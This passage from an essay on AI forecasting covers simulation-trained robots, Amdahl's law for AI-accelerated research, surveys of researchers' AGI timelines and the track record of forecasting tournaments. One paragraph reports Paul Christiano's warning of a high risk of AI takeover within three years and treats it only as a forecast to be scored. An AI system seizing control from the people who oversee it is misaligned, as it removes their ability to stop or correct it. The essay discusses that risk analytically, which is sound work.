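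Robots' early physical successes also came in places with little variety. The factory arm repeated one movement in a space that engineers had arranged for it, and the aircraft flew through empty sky. People can't remove the variety from a family kitchen, and the rules of football don't let them remove it from a match.

### Practice in simulation

Simulation gives robots some of the advantages that programs have in mathematics. Ten thousand simulated robots practising at normal speed accumulate more than a year of experience in an hour, and the program can reset them all instantly. Ace practises in a simulator. According to Robohub, its control system uses model-free reinforcement learning, which does not first build an explicit model of what each action will do.

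Training robots in simulation works well when the simulated physics is accurate. A table-tennis ball is light and nearly always round, and engineers can measure how air and spin bend its path. It touches the racket for about a thousandth of a second. The robot always stands at the same end of the same table. Walking suits simulation too, because feet meet the ground in fairly predictable ways and random variations during training cover most of the simulation's errors.

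Soft contact is harder to simulate. The humanoid that Shao and colleagues trained kicked less accurately in reality than in simulation, probably because the simulated ball was rigid. Clothes, food and wet dishes deform in more complicated ways than a football does.

Better simulated physics would not be enough for housework, however. The best entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge earned only 26 per cent of the possible score, even in a simulator, where no motor overheats and the world is the one the program trained for. Its creators had 10,000 demonstrations, or about 1,200 hours, of people steering the simulated robots through the same fifty chores. The remaining difficulty must lie largely in how long and varied the chores are. Simulation is therefore closing the gap quickly for short, repetitive skills such as running and returning a ball, but much more slowly for long jobs. A football match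 is somewhere in between, because the rules and the field stay the same but the opponents keep changing what they do.

### Whether AI research will speed up robotics

People who expect robots to win at football early can argue that AI will soon do the robotics research itself. AI has already done some of it. In 2023 researchers at Nvidia and several universities used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards for reinforcement learning. GPT-4's rewards worked better than human experts' rewards on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. Faster kernels, like the one Claude Fable wrote, also let a team run more simulated practice on the same chips.

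The overall gain depends on how much of a project AI can speed up. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a robotics team spends half its time on design and programming and half on building robots and testing them. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the project becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even if design and programming took no time at all, the project would only be twice as fast, because motors would still have to arrive from the factory and somebody would still have to see whether the robot got up after a fall.

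Mathematics involves almost no physical work, so a more capable model can speed up nearly all of it. This is a good reason to expect the gap between machines' mental and physical abilities to widen for a while, even if robots keep improving quickly.

AI could also shorten the physical half, by designing robots that need fewer prototypes or simulators that replace more of the tests. If it cut that half to a quarter of its length as well, the same project would run 1 ÷ (0.125 + 0.05) ≈ 5.7 times as fast, and twenty-four years of work at today's pace would take a little over four. That would make RoboCup's 2050 goal much more plausible. But it would require simulators that predict how a soft ball leaves a moving foot or what happens when two players collide, and football robots did not have such simulators in 2026.

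## Whether dated predictions carry information

Simon, Minsky and Kurzweil became famous partly for their bold, dated predictions. Testing whether such predictions carry information also requires counting the cautious forecasts that people rarely quote. Since 2012, researchers have collected old predictions, polled thousands of AI researchers and run forecasting tournaments with fixed success criteria.

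### Why famous failures mislead

A forecast that missed badly makes a better story than a cautious one. Muehlhauser quotes two cautious forecasts. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for about fifteen years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". In 1977 John McCarthy said his field's goals would take "five to 500 years". Nobody can show that either forecast was too optimistic until the 2460s, so neither is useful as an anecdote about failed predictions.

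Published predictions can misrepresent what a field believes if researchers who expect early dates are more likely to publish them. Imagine 100 researchers, ten of whom expect human-level machines within twenty years. If eight of those ten publish a date and only five of the other ninety do, 62 per cent of the published dates will be early, although only 10 per cent of the researchers expect such machines that soon. AI Impacts argues in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that people are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it, and estimates that such effects move the median public prediction by less than a decade.

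Career choices are probably a larger source of bias. People who expect human-level machines soon have more reason to make a career of building them, so even a poll of every expert would be biased toward early dates. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that bias at decades.

### What ordinary researchers expected in 1972

Donald Michie's 1972 survey, published in 1973, is the best evidence of what less famous researchers thought. Its respondents worked in or near machine intelligence in Britain and the United States. Of these, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent in more than fifty.

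Katja Grace of AI Impacts calculated the median answer in Michie's survey as fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that most later surveys have given medians of thirty to forty years, so this supposedly over-optimistic generation predicted a longer wait than later respondents did. But the respondents had few answers to choose from, and anyone who expected thirty-five years may have had to round up to fifty. Michie published little about the method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

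Nearly six in ten respondents were too optimistic, since no machine could do nearly all intellectual work by December 2026. But if one arrives in 2036, respondents who predicted fifty years will have been off by fourteen years out of sixty-four, a much smaller relative error than Simon and Newell made about chess.

Muehlhauser concluded in 2016 that early optimism about AI was real but people often exaggerate it. He placed its peak between 1956 and 1973. He could not establish how many researchers shared it, because the vast majority of early publications predicted no date and doubters may have had less motive to write. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A search for individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two of them by Moravec. AI researchers themselves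 introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they warned that expectations had risen too high.

### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted years were common.

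Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions most often gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. These made up 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). One explanation is that a date twenty years away is close enough to make the work seem important but too distant for the forecaster to be embarrassed if it is wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence for this explanation. They also concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

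That second conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala thought the column recorded whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field.

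| Forecasters | Predicted a wait of 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years. This fits the idea that optimists choose that career. However, the groups are small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which leaves out duplicates and survey results, has 65 predictions instead of the original 95. Only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers in it made their predictions after 2000.

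Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the whole collection, and inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, showed why this doesn't follow. Thirty people might make forecasts in 1990 and thirty more in 2000, with ten in each group saying AI is ten years away, ten saying twenty and ten saying thirty. By 2012, all twenty of the ten-year forecasts would have failed, along with ten of the twenty-year ones. The failed forecasts would average about 13 years, compared with 20 for the full set, even though both groups forecast in the same way. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the rest, and if they don't, forecasters' habits have probably changed.

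The earliest public statements do stand out. All six from before 1980 gave a wait below the collection's median of thirty years. If early and late forecasters had the same habits, the probability of that would be

(1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent.

Predictions from before and after 2000, by contrast, give similar waits for human-level machines. This could mean that people said "thirty years" whatever happened, but an unchanged wait can also be reasonable. If human-level machines had a constant 2 per cent chance of arriving in any year, the median wait would be about 34 years, and it would still be about 34 years after two decades without success.

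### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

A more cynical theory is that people predict the event will happen just before they die. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked at people's predictions of when humans would copy their minds into computers. Each predicted date reportedly matched the year in which the person who made it would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law after her and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly heard the story second-hand, and nobody kept the data.

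The law does not hold for predictions of human-level machines. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, an eleven-year window would have contained 18 per cent by chance.

Age is an even better test. If the law held exactly, seventy-year-olds would predict much shorter waits than thirty-year-olds, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. AI Impacts found −0.017, almost no relationship. The law might still hold for predictions about copying minds, since that could save the forecaster's life directly, but the evidence for this is weak because the data set has been lost.

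### Asking thousands of researchers

Surveys reduce the bias toward people who like to publish dates. Grace has led four for AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but had not published the 2024 results by October 2025. She invites researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals to estimate when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than matching people at nearly all intellectual work, because "every task" includes physical ones.

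| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for tasks hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The questions were almost identical, though the 2023 survey drew respondents from six conferences and journals instead of two. The most likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. Forecasters should change their minds when something surprises them, but such a large change also suggests that the 2022 respondents had underestimated progress in their own field.

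The gap between the last two columns is harder to defend. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. The survey put the two questions to different, randomly chosen groups, so individual respondents did not contradict themselves. The group asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made complete automation seem more remote. Quoting only one of these dates leaves out how much the wording of the question changed the answers.

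The way a question is asked also affects the forecast. AI Impacts found that people give later dates when a survey names a year and asks for the probability than when it names a probability and asks for the year. In a different survey, people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

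The published date also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. They fit a curve to each person's estimates and then merge the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) noted in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If three researchers put the chance of success by 2040 at 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the mean is 40 per cent but the median is 20 per cent.

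The 15 per cent response rate in 2023 is a smaller worry. The invitations hid the topic, so people with strong views about AI's future had no special reason to reply. A similar survey by other researchers got 4 per cent.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Several recent AI forecasts have been too pessimistic, although people had come to expect the opposite after the early failures. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters, people with exceptional records at forecasting, mostly on politics and economics. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

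AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Their Brier scores are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84.

Both groups would have done much better by saying 50 per cent.

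Language models also did better than expected on the tournament's three other AI benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so bad luck is a less likely explanation for the miss. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for all four results gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500. These figures assume that the results were independent, but the same improvements in language models contributed to all four. Even if the results were as closely linked as possible, the superforecasters' joint probability would be at most 2.3 per cent.

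The participants overestimated carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median expert expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 10,000.

Newer panels have made similar mistakes about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey of experts, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their errors. In one survey the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.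 The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

LEAP's forecast for mathematics was also too slow. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the experts gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. AI did so in 2026, with the Navier–Stokes equations and then the Riemann hypothesis. The experts' score for that forecast is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Some of the sceptics had argued that AI could not make the deep conceptual breakthroughs required. Others had ruled out the early dates because the prize rules impose a wait of at least two years after publication, although the question was about solving a problem, not receiving the prize.

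At the start of 2025, 421 AI enthusiasts, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, made forecasts about AI for the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts were good for several benchmarks but poor for AI's effects on the world, underestimating AI companies' revenue by almost half.

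| Forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Software problems solved, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybersecurity problems solved, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
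| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too slow |

The last row comes from LEAP's experts, surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and doubled before the survey closed, because the evaluator METR had tested a new Anthropic model.

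### Current forecasts

Present forecasts range from a few years to most of a century, partly because they are about different events. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. A risk can be high without being more likely than not, so his warning could be sound even if no takeover happens by then. If "high" meant 30 per cent, he would score 0.09 in that case. A takeover also differs from human-level machine intelligence, because it requires machines that people can't stop, but those machines would not have to be good at every job.

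OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it reported that it had met its previous goal, an "automated research intern". The 2028 date is a target, like RoboCup's, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met the earlier goal. Still, OpenAI deserves more attention than a company that only announces goals, because it sees its unreleased models every day and has met one goal on the way.

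Independent forecasters who take such dates seriously have often revised their own. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Lifland's median dates for AGI as 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The changes followed new benchmark results and corrections to his forecasting model. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put his own median at 2070 in 2018. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should have anticipated the next change.

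LEAP's panel expects a longer wait. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, to which both groups gave an 80 per cent chance. Including the other 20 per cent, the experts' probability for 2050 is only

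0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent.

Their answers put the conditional probability at 75 per cent by 2065. If we draw a straight line between these points, the overall probability reaches 50 per cent in about 2057.

LEAP's organisers at first misleadingly reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The figure was the experts' estimate of the share of panelists who would say in 2030 that a rapid-progress scenario came closest to what had happened. An expert who is certain that 23 in every 100 panelists will choose that scenario gives it no chance of being the majority's choice. The organisers corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

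LEAP's dates for AGI are probably too late. The panel gave them before AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, and it had already underestimated progress in programming and mathematics. But a program can check the answers in both subjects, whereas the definition of AGI covers every kind of office work. In November 2026, the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. A median in the 2030s seems easier to defend than 2028 or 2050, though nobody can calculate how much earlier the date should be.

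### Which methods have done better

In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that extended existing trends and another that assumed no change were both more accurate than the individual forecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. This is fairly good evidence for trends and medians, but it comes from only 38 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Many of them were about slow-moving quantities or dramatic events that did not happen, and simple rules do well on such questions.

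Extrapolating a trend gives too low a forecast when growth speeds up. Many people who forecast AI companies' revenue for 2025 expected it to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold from the best later estimate of the starting point, $6.4 billion. Tripling would have given $19.2 billion. Extrapolation also fails when the trend measures the wrong thing. Moravec's curve correctly forecast the speed of home computers, but it could not be used to predict when the software would arrive.

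Expert judgement has a mixed record. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the whole tournament, but on the four AI benchmarks experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for superforecasters. Knowing the field evidently helped, but even the experts thought the outcomes unlikely. Discussion did not reliably bring forecasts closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, on the question of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists, the spread of superforecasters' median dates shrank by 42 per cent during the tournament, while the spread of experts' dates tripled.

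Armstrong and Sotala plausibly attributed experts' poor dates to a lack of quick feedback. People learn to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts a human-level machine for 2045 cannot soon find out. They also argued that people can schedule hard work much better than new ideas, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that needed ideas. They inferred from its age that a proof was probably not close; Levent Alpöge and Claude found one fourteen years later.

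Explicit models may improve on intuition because other people can check their assumptions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) favoured models over expert judgement, but based this partly on five case studies chosen for their fame.

Analogies with the past work only as long as the conditions stay the same. Some LEAP panelists pointed out that mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. At that rate, the probability of solving at least one more within five years is

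1 − *e*^(−5/25) ≈ 18 per cent,

close to the 20 per cent that the panel gave AI for 2030. The arithmetic is sound, but the rate came from a period when people worked without capable AI.

Insiders predicted better in that case. In January 2025 the head of DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and expected to need another year or year and a half. OpenAI, a rival, solved it about nineteen months later, so the date was nearly right. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. But company insiders also made the self-driving car forecasts that Brooks collected, and by his account none had come true. Insiders see results first, but they also have products to sell. Nobody seems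 to have scored a large, unselected set of their predictions, so the evidence for trusting them is weaker than the evidence for trusting trends.

Success at short-term forecasts also doesn't identify who is right about distant ones. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected a longer wait. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had no clear relationship to beliefs about long-term risks. One of the tournament's next questions, which come due in 2030, is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. Their squared errors will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he has, and both below 0.01 if he hasn't.
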